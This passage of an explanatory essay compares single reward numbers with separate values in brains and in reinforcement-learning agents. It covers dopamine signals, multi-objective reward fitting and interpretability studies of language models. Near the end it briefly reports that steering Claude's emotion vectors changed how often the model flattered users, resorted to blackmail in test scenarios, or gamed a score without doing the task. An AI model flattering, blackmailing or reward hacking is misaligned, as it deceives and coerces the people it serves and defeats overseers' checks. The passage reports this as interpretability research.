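If the agent can use only the field and the nest, it should spend half its days in each, averaging 5 units of food and 2 of risk. An engineer might try to produce this behaviour by rewarding food and subtracting a penalty for each unit of risk. The agent then does best by going to the field every day if the penalty is below 2.5, and by never going if it is above 2.5. At exactly 2.5, every split of days between the field and the nest ties, including going to the field every day, which breaks the limit. Hamidi and Deacon note that the best policy for such a goal may have to be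 random, whereas a single reward number always allows a best policy without randomness.

The same goal breaks the condition that Bowling and colleagues call independence. The animal should prefer the forest edge to the field, because the field exceeds the limit. But if it tosses a coin each morning and stays in the nest on heads, the field yields on average 5 units of food for 2 of risk, and the edge 2 for 0.5. The field no longer exceeds the limit and yields more food, so the animal should now prefer it. Adding the same chance of the same alternative to both options has reversed the animal's preference.

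Hamidi and Deacon think animals have goals of this kind because hunger, thirst and temperature have lethal limits. But the example works only if the limit is on *average* risk. An animal dies of dehydration when its water level falls too low, whatever its average level, and an ordinary reward can include a large penalty for that event.

Some goals put one aim strictly first. A delivery robot might have to take the safest route and consider speed only when two routes are equally safe. If safety means the number of collisions, one number is enough, because the robot can minimise 1,000 points per collision plus one per minute, as long as no trip takes 1,000 minutes. But *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) proves that no single number can represent the ordering if the first measure can take any value on a continuous scale, such as the probability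 of a collision. Each probability would need its own range of numbers to rank trips by speed, and there are too many probabilities for each to have one. The monkeys that chose between bundles of drinks did not have such strict priorities, since they gave up some blackcurrant juice for enough grape juice.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove more generally that a goal combining several rewards can be reduced to one number only if it is equivalent to a weighted sum of them. They require the single number to rank every possible way of behaving in the right order, and they do not let the engineer add a memory of past events to the agent's situation. If the number only had to make one chosen behaviour the best, the engineer could give a reward of 1 for each prescribed action and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because, they argue,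 agents in complex environments rarely find the best behaviour, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

### Alternatives to a single number

Engineers often train AI systems by showing people two attempts at a task, asking which is better and fitting a reward number to the answers. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) also let people answer that two attempts are incomparable. If one attempt at a drive scores 8 for speed and 3 for safety, and another scores 5 and 7, neither is better on both counts. Such answers violate completeness, the condition that a person can always rank two options or call them equally good, so Drago and colleagues fit a list of rewards instead of a single number. This makes fitting harder, because the error is no longer shaped like a bowl with one lowest point.

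*LEMUR* (2026) more directly learns a separate reward model for each objective, using feedback specific to that objective. Other proposals keep one reward but give the agent a memory. Abel and Ho describe 2025 work by Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues in which the agent also uses a running stock, so it can pursue goals such as keeping a total within a range. This resembles the bodily set-points of Juechems and Summerfield, where the value of a drink depends on how much water is already in the animal's body.

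*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 ways of specifying goals and found none that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise. The single reward number remains popular partly because good learning algorithms exist for it.

These limits matter less to the dispute about the brain than they might seem to. Rolls's reward-specific values share a common scale, so if the brain weights them by current need and adds them up, a single number can represent the total. An animal with Rolls's separate values and an animal with Sripada's common currency could therefore have exactly the same goals.

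### When needs change

The two animals could still learn differently. Suppose a hungry and thirsty monkey can go left or right. On average, going left yields 0.9 units of food and 0.1 of water, and going right yields 0.2 of food and 0.8 of water. At first the monkey values a unit of each equally, so both weights are 1. It then eats its fill, which lowers the weight on food to 0.2.

| | Food | Water | Value when hungry | Value after eating |
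|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.28 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.8 = 0.84 |

A monkey that has stored the expected amounts of food and water can work out immediately that it should go right, but one that has stored only the totals still values each side at 1.0. If it corrects a tenth of each error, trying each side once will bring its values to 0.928 for left and 0.984 for right. It does then learn to go right, but only by collecting food it no longer wants.

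The monkey that adapts immediately uses this formula:

value of an option = sum over outcomes of (current weight × expected amount)

When outcomes arrive over many steps, the expected amount of each is a discounted total, like value in ordinary reinforcement learning. Computer scientists call these totals successor features. "Features" are whatever the agent keeps track of, here food and water, and "successor" refers to what follows from the present situation.

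Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain does something similar. In their model, an animal learns a value for each kind of reward from a separate prediction error, and multiplies these values by its current drives when it chooses. They tested the model in a simulated room of 36 squares containing three kinds of object, only one of which was valuable at a time. When the valuable object changed, the model adapted much faster than ordinary temporal-difference learning. It did about as well as the successor representation, an older method that stores how often the agent expects to visit every square from every other, but needed only 108 numbers (36 × 3) instead of 1,296 (36 × 36).

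The simulated agents still needed some retraining after each change. Millidge and colleagues attribute this to imperfect learning, but stored predictions would be limited even if learning were perfect, because they depend on how the agent behaved when it learned them. Suppose a door leads to a room with food on one side and water on the other, and a hungry agent has always turned towards the food. Its prediction for the door will include almost no water. When it becomes thirsty, it will undervalue the door until it learns what happens if it turns the other way. Planning with a map of the rooms would avoid this error but require more computation at the time of choice.

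An experiment with rats shows how quickly animals can revalue a reward. The rats learned that one lever signalled a sweet liquid and the other an unpleasantly salty one. The experimenters then gave them drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. If they had stored only a single total value for that lever, they would have kept avoiding it, because the salty liquid had always been unpleasant.

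Treating the animal's needs as part of its situation, as Hamidi and Deacon suggest, would not have been enough here. A rat could learn separate totals for the salt lever when it has enough salt and when it lacks salt, but only after experiencing both states. To choose correctly the first time it lacked salt, it had to know that the lever meant salt, and some signal from its body had to raise the value of salt in particular.

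### What dopamine neurons signal

If the brain learns separate values, it might need a separate teaching signal for each. The best-known candidate is the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which fire more than usual when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* describes this activity as a prediction error in subjective value.

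The main evidence that this signal combines different rewards is Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2014), *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions*. Two monkeys learned that six pictures predicted different juices, some in a fixed amount and some as a gamble between a small and a large amount. The experimenters used the monkeys' choices to express the value of each picture in millilitres of blackcurrant juice, then showed the pictures one at a time while recording from dopamine neurons.

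Of the 77 neurons they analysed, about two thirds responded significantly more as the picture's value rose. Pictures of equal value produced indistinguishable responses even when they predicted different juices or different risks. Lak and colleagues report the same pattern for rewards as different as juice and food. The responses also vary with how much a monkey values the same reward at different times. Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, had monkeys bid for juice and found that dopamine responses rose and fell with the bids, even when the amount of juice was the same.

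This looks like a common currency for learning, as Sripada's account requires. But value explained only a little over a quarter of the variation in the responses that Lak and colleagues recorded, so the responses could also carry other signals. Millidge and colleagues, who include Lak, therefore reanalysed the recordings of 19 neurons from the food experiment, in which one monkey saw pictures that predicted either juice or banana.

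The monkey's two favourite rewards were the largest amount of juice and the largest amount of banana. The correlation between neurons' responses to the pictures predicting these two rewards was close to zero. If every neuron carried the same error signal, the neurons that responded strongly to one picture should also have responded strongly to the other. Two neurons fired substantially less than usual when the picture predicted the largest amount of banana. In 7 of the 19 neurons, the effect of value depended significantly on whether the reward was juice or banana.

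All 19 neurons nonetheless fired more as value rose, and most seemed to carry a mixture of the two errors. They resemble the mixed pair of neurons in the first section. The pair's combined firing followed value, while the difference between the two neurons showed which reward it was. Lak's conclusion can therefore hold for the average across neurons and Millidge's for single neurons. The evidence for mixing comes from a few cells in one monkey, and Millidge and colleagues call it preliminary. The separation is clearer in fruit flies, where different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water and courtship.

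Even a teaching signal that combines all rewards may depend on reward-specific values. Millidge and colleagues discuss an experiment in which rats ate their fill of one of two rewards. On the first trial afterwards, the cue for that reward caused less dopamine release than the cue for the other, even before the rats had received that reward again. The brain must have updated the value of that reward specifically before it produced the dopamine signal.

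### Errors without a change in value

A more revealing test changes the reward but keeps its total value the same. Suppose the left side in the earlier example switches from 0.9 units of food and 0.1 of water to 0.1 of food and 0.9 of water. For a monkey that is hungry and thirsty, the total is still 1.0, so an error signal based on total value stays at zero. Separate errors would be −0.8 for food and +0.8 for water. A monkey that learned only from the total would not notice the switch, and the next time it was thirsty but not hungry, it would have no reason to go left.

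In an experiment with rats, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, sometimes changed the number of drops and sometimes only the flavour. Dopamine neurons briefly fired more in response to extra drops and also to a new flavour. So these neurons respond to more than errors in value, although a brief burst could signal only that something unexpected has happened, and not what it was. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, report that the combined activity of groups of dopamine neurons does carry information about what was unexpected.

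However, differences between dopamine neurons need not correspond to kinds of reward. In 2024 Rachel Lee and colleagues proposed that each neuron signals the prediction error for a different aspect of the animal's situation, such as its position. In that model the neurons respond differently even if food and water are combined into a single reward number. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues describe dopamine signals that register unexpected actions and carry no value. To show that the brain has a separate teaching signal for each kind of reward, experimenters would have to vary the kind of reward while holding value, position and movement constant, and record from many more than 19 neurons.

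### Learning from the outcomes themselves

A reward number of 1.0 doesn't show whether the reward was food, water or a mixture. But a monkey also tastes what it receives, so it can learn how much food and water to expect on each side by comparing its expectations with what arrives, without using the reward number.

The monkey can even work out its own weights. Suppose that after its meal, it receives 0.9 units of food and 0.1 of water, for a reward of 0.28. It then receives 0.2 units of food and 0.8 of water, for a reward of 0.84. Only one pair of weights fits both results, 0.2 for food and 1 for water, so two experiences are enough to recover the weights. The monkey can then use them to evaluate places where it has never been while full.

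This recovery has limits. If food and water always came in equal amounts, the monkey could work out only the sum of the two weights. It would also need some experience of reward after its needs changed, unless it could sense the change directly, as the salt-deprived rats apparently did. A learner also cannot recover the difference between two outcomes from the reward if it cannot perceive that difference.

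Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent trained on one reward number might develop separate internal rewards, much as evolution produced animals with hunger and thirst. They think it would have to modify its own structure to do so, and that engineers would do better to build the separate rewards in. An agent with a flexible enough memory may not need to modify itself, since it could learn to predict food and water separately within its existing structure.

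Training on a single reward number favours separate predictions for each outcome when the weights on the outcomes keep changing, because an agent that makes these predictions will earn more reward than one that stores totals. If the weights never change, the totals lead to the same choices and take up less memory.

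## What artificial networks trained on one reward number represent

Experimenters can answer this question more directly for artificial neural networks than for brains, because they can read the activity of every unit, change any connection and repeat the training from a new start. The results show that a network trained on one reward number can develop separate signals for different goods, and that the signals it develops depend heavily on what it can perceive.

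### How one number changes many weights

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, or weight. In a policy-gradient method, the network gives each possible action a probability, takes one action at random according to those probabilities, and adjusts its weights after receiving the reward. Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, write the direction of the adjustment as

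∇J = Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | u₁…uₜ) × (Rₜ − vₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at time t, π is its probability given all the inputs u so far, Rₜ is the total reward from then on, and vₜ is the network's prediction of that total. The difference Rₜ − vₜ is a single number. ∇log π is a list with one entry for every weight, giving the direction of weight change that would make the same action more likely in the same situation. The reward therefore sets the size and sign of the change, and the situation and action determine which weights change.

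Suppose a network has one input for food on the left and another for water on the left. Each input connects to two outputs, "go left" and "go right". All the weights start at zero, so the network goes each way half the time. It predicts a reward of 0.6 and gets 1, a surplus of 0.4. For the connection from an active input to "go left", the entry in the list is 0.5 if the network went left and −0.5 if it went right. The entry is 0 for any connection from an inactive input. Each row below starts from the same untrained network.

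| Input | Action | Change in food-to-left weight | Change in water-to-left weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Left | +0.2 | 0 |
| Water | Left | 0 | +0.2 |
| Water | Right | 0 | −0.2 |

The surplus is 0.4 every time, but it changes one weight for food and another for water. A network trained on a single reward number can therefore develop separate states for the two.

The trained network need not represent food and water separately. If both always required the same action, their weights would become similar, and a later unit could treat both inputs as "something good on the left". Sripada finds a common currency in the learning phase of these methods, but we cannot infer from this whether the trained network contains one.

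### Networks trained on the juice-choice task

Song and colleagues trained networks on the task that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had given their monkeys. They used two recurrent networks, whose units feed back onto one another and so can hold information over time. The decision network received the offers as input and chose between them. The value network received the decision network's activity and choices, and predicted future reward. This prediction supplied vₜ in the formula. According to the commentary *Neural networks subtract and conquer*, Miconi also found in a related project that subtracting an expected reward was essential, but assumed that the prediction was available.

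One drop of juice B earned a reward of 0.1. A drop of juice A earned 2.2 times as much in one version of the task and 4.1 times as much in another. The trained networks' choices implied exchange rates of 1A = 2.0B and 1A = 4.0B, respectively, so the networks had learned how much each juice was worth from the reward alone.

In the half second before the decision, about 60 per cent of the active units in the value network tracked the offer value of A or of B. About 20 per cent tracked the chosen value, and another 20 per cent tracked the choice itself, as chosen juice neurons do. Although the value network's only output was one number, the predicted reward, most of its active units represented a value tied to one juice.

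The inputs already indicated the type and amount of juice on each side, so the network only had to learn what a drop of each was worth. As in the monkey recordings, some apparent offer value units may have tracked only the number of drops. Even random connections would make some units respond more to one juice than the other. Counting such units before and after training would show how many training had produced.

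The value network guided learning but took no part in choosing, so removing it after training would not change any choices. Units that resemble all three types of OFC neuron can therefore exist in a network that plays no part in choosing, and recordings alone could not reveal that it plays none. Song and colleagues suggest that the OFC may similarly matter more for learning a task than for performing it. That would fit the rats that needed the OFC for a new pair of pellets but not for a familiar pair. It fits the monkeys less well, since currents in the OFC biased their choices between familiar juices.

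In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang trained 20 networks of 256 units on five tasks, including choices between risky offers, between bundles and among three goods. The same units produced both the predicted reward and the choice. Each unit either excited or inhibited all its targets, as most cortical neurons do.

The networks stored the worth of each good mainly in the weights of their input connections. Battista and his co-authors trained 50 more networks, varying the worth of one good from network to network. The average weight of the connections from the input for that good's quantity explained 84 per cent of the variation in the exchange rates that the networks' choices implied. When the experimenters cut all the connections among the units, the networks could no longer choose, but information about the offers' values remained. The input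 connections computed the values, and the connections among the units compared them.

Some units received input about only one offer, and others received a balanced mixture. Across the population, the largest pattern of variation followed the value of the chosen good, regardless of which good it was, and the next largest followed which good was chosen.

Silencing the excitatory units that tracked chosen value, a general value signal, reduced accuracy at least as much as silencing those that tracked the choice. This is evidence that chosen value signals do more than reflect a finished decision, although silencing excitatory units could also reduce accuracy by upsetting the balance of the circuit. In the trained networks, units for one choice mainly excited inhibitory units that suppressed the other choice, whereas all the pools in Rolls's attractor network share the same inhibition.

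As in the earlier experiment, each good had its own input channels. Neither set of networks had an input for hunger or thirst, so a good's value could change only if the weights changed.

### A separate learner for each need

Some engineers separate the rewards themselves. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) simulated agents that moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated near a different corner. An agent could see the nine squares around it and sense its own level of each resource. The levels started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. An agent that stayed in one corner filled one need while the other three grew.

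One kind of agent had a single network that learned from one combined reward. The other had four networks, each rewarded only for meeting its own need, although all four received the whole view and all the levels. The two agents had about the same total number of weights. The four-network agent kept a separate value for each need, as in Rolls's account, then added these values to get a total for each action and chose the action with the highest total. If the food network's estimates were 3 for left and 1 for right, and the water network's were 1 and 4, the totals would be 4 and 5 and the agent would go right.

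The agent with a single learner did better when it began with a longer period of random moves. The agent with separate learners did at least as well as the best single learner, with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues explain this by conflict among the needs. When the food learner prevails, the agent goes to places that the water learner would not have chosen, and the water learner learns about them.

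Halfway through the 30,000 steps, the experimenters fixed one level at 20, far above its target. The single learner then had trouble keeping its other levels steady and did not clearly recover, while the separate learners were almost unaffected.

The reward formulas may explain much of this difference. If dᵢ is need i's distance from its target, the single learner's reward was the reduction in √(Σ dᵢ⁴), while each separate learner's reward was the reduction in dᵢ² for its own need. The table gives the reward for reducing a food shortage from 3 to 2 when one other need is away from its target.

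| Other need's distance from its target | Single learner's reward | Food learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.87 | 5 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 5 |

Fixing a level at 20 put it 15 units from its target, so the single learner received almost no reward for any other improvement. A single learner rewarded for reducing the sum of the squared distances would still have received a reward of 5. Comparing that learner with the four separate ones would isolate the effect of separation.

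*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Dulberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this work. Agents with separate learners again explored without added randomness and coped better with changing environments. They also kept their needs in balance as the number of needs grew. These simulations show that separate values can help an agent learn, but not whether a single learner would develop them, because the researchers built the separation in.

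### From several criteria to one score

A language model gets most of its knowledge before it receives any reward. In pretraining, it learns to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text, mostly written by people. In post-training, developers train it to act as an assistant, often by rewarding responses that people prefer.

Developers usually want an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, but the reward often combines these criteria into one score. Drago and colleagues describe the most common way of fitting this score, the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses have scores of u and w, a person prefers the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(u − w)). With scores of 2 and 1, people prefer the first response about 73 per cent of the time.

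Suppose one response rates 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and another rates 1 and 3. If the score is the sum, both get 4, and the model predicts an even split between them. It predicts the same for two identical responses, so we can't tell from the score whether a person is torn between two responses or sees no difference.

Drago and colleagues' model keeps the differences between two responses separate for each criterion. These differences are 2 and −2 for the two conflicting responses, and 0 and 0 for the identical ones. The more widely the differences are spread, the higher the probability the model assigns to the answer "incomparable". Other methods collect feedback on each criterion separately, or ask people to judge under a stated weighting, but Drago and colleagues note that these effectively reduce the problem to a single objective. Keeping the criteria separate for longer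 preserves information about conflicts between them, though developers who release one model for everybody still have to choose a balance.

A language model trained on one combined score can still represent the separate criteria behind it. A request for medical advice and a request for help with fraud contain different words, so the same score can change different weights, as it did for food and water. The model also learned to distinguish such requests in pretraining, so it is hard to tell how much of what researchers find inside it comes from reward.

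### Value signals in language models

Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained simple decoders to find signals of expected reward in the activity inside language models. They found that a small subset of units carried most of the information. They called some of these units "value neurons" because their activity predicted the value of the model's current position in a problem. Others, which they called "dopamine neurons", tracked the prediction error at each step of reasoning.

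The value neurons carried over to other datasets and models, and Xu and Yuksekgonul provide causal evidence that these neurons encode information about reward. The activity of the dopamine neurons could guide a search for better lines of reasoning.

The reward-related information in this work is about things such as whether an answer is correct, so decoding across datasets resembles the scans in which people read or heard about the same sum of money. It shows that a signal generalises across problems but does not test whether it generalises across different kinds of reward. Expected reward and confidence also coincide when only correct answers earn a reward, and Xu and Yuksekgonul use value neurons to predict a model's confidence. An experimenter could separate the two by giving larger rewards for correct answers to some kinds of question. A neuron that tracks expected reward should then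 respond more to the higher-reward questions, even when the model is equally confident about both kinds.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic studied a much wider range of states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's leading models at the time. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns that also occurred in neutral text. This gave them an "emotion vector" for each emotion, a pattern of activity characteristic of that emotion.

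The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking a painkiller, feeling great and wanting more. Changing only the dose in the message, from a safe 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, made the "terrified" vector more active in the later stages of processing.

The dimension along which the vectors varied most followed valence and accounted for 26 per cent of their variation. A second dimension roughly followed arousal and accounted for another 15 per cent. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, the correlations between the ratings and these dimensions were 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. The two dimensions resemble Russell's core affect, but more than half of the variation lay outside them, so the model also represented differences between emotions of similar valence and arousal.

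These patterns are weak evidence about the effects of reward. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that even a simple analysis of the emotion words might recover a similar structure. They also explain that pretraining would favour such representations because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so knowing the writer's emotion helps to predict the text. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, adds that training pushes models to act like characters with human-like traits. The juice-choice networks never saw human text, so their value signals cannot have come from it, but they represented only a few goods.

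Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affected choices. They wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the activities in every pair, in both orders. They used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

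To test whether emotion vectors causally affect preference, the researchers added one to the model's activity while it processed the names of half the activities, and left the other half unaltered. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the altered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had picked an activity half the time against some alternative, it would now pick it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and about 15 per cent with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the size of each vector's effect closely tracked its original correlation with preference.

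Outside these questions, the vectors also changed how often the model flattered users, resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, or got a high score without doing the intended task. Sofroniew and colleagues call such effects "functional emotions" and stress that they do not imply the model feels anything.

A representation of an emotion can be active without being the assistant's own state. For example, a model needs to represent grief to continue a story about a grieving widow. The emotion vectors mostly followed whichever emotion was relevant to the current passage, so the same vector could be active for the user, the assistant or a fictional character. When the user's emotion differed from the one that suited a reply, activity at the end of the user's message was almost unrelated to activity just before the reply began (a correlation of 0.11). The activity just before the reply was a much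 better predictor of the reply's emotional tone (a correlation of 0.87). It is also more plausibly a state of the assistant, because it helps to shape what the assistant does next.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting signal of a speaker's emotion, including emotions the speaker hid or had no occasion to express. They trained a decoder to distinguish 15 emotions. It was right between 39 and 83 per cent of the time on the kinds of dialogue used for training, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content. A lasting signal may be unnecessary, because the model can retrieve information from earlier in a conversation when it becomes relevant.

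### Three tests for artificial systems

Brain research suggests testing whether an artificial system ties value to particular outcomes, whether devaluing one outcome changes its choices without retraining, and whether the resulting state guides action towards a goal.

The juice-choice networks represent value tied to particular outcomes for the goods that their inputs distinguish, and the agents with separate learners do so by design. The evidence from language models is less clear. Value neurons signal expected success, not a particular kind of reward. Emotion vectors represent different emotions, but the "blissful" vector raised the scores of varied activities, as a general signal of goodness would. The vectors' effects on preference may come mainly from the valence they share. To test this, experimenters could remove the valence component from each vector and add only the remainder. If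 the remainders of "proud" and "calm" favoured different activities, the model's preferences would depend on more than general valence.

The juice-choice networks cannot pass a devaluation test without retraining, because they have no signal for satiety and store each good's value in fixed weights. An experimenter could mimic satiety by weakening the input connections for one good, much as synapses weaken with use in Rolls's model of satiety. The grid agents receive their current needs as inputs, so they can change their value estimates as soon as a need is met, provided that training covered similar levels. Dulberg and colleagues fixed the agents' level of one resource at 20 and measured whether they kept their other needs in balance. This does not establish that the agents stopped seeking the resource they no longer needed.

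Language models can change their choices when a user tells them that something has lost its value. To rule out that they are just obeying an instruction, the test has to resemble the one with pictures and foods that monkeys failed after OFC lesions. A model could learn during a conversation that one tool obtains outcome X and another obtains outcome Y, then read that X has become useless, with no mention of the tools. It should switch to the tool that obtains Y, and its internal value for X should fall while its value for Y stays the same. Restoring the old value for X inside the model should bring back the old choice. Adding "hostile" to the name of an activity is only part of such a test because it imposes a change in value from outside, as a current applied to the OFC does. In the full test, the value of X should change because of what the model knows about X.

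**Action towards a goal.** In the networks that Song and colleagues trained, the value units guided learning, not action. In the later networks, units that carried value contributed to choices, but each good required only one response, so the experiment could not show whether the networks would use a different response to get the same good. The agents in the grid had to travel to their resources, but they looked only a short way ahead. Each step of delay halved the weight of a reward, so a reward four steps later counted for a sixteenth as much as an immediate one.

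The emotion vectors come closest to Rolls's narrower definition of emotion, in which a current value controls behaviour, in the test scenarios where they changed what the model did. The preference questions are weaker evidence because the model only named an activity, without doing it or receiving anything for it. A better experiment would give a model a task with several routes to the same outcome, then block the route it had started on. If a single internal state tracked the value of that outcome, persisted or returned after the block, and led the model to a new route, it would have the role that Rolls gives to emotion. Removing that state should then make the model abandon the outcome without making it worse at pursuing others.
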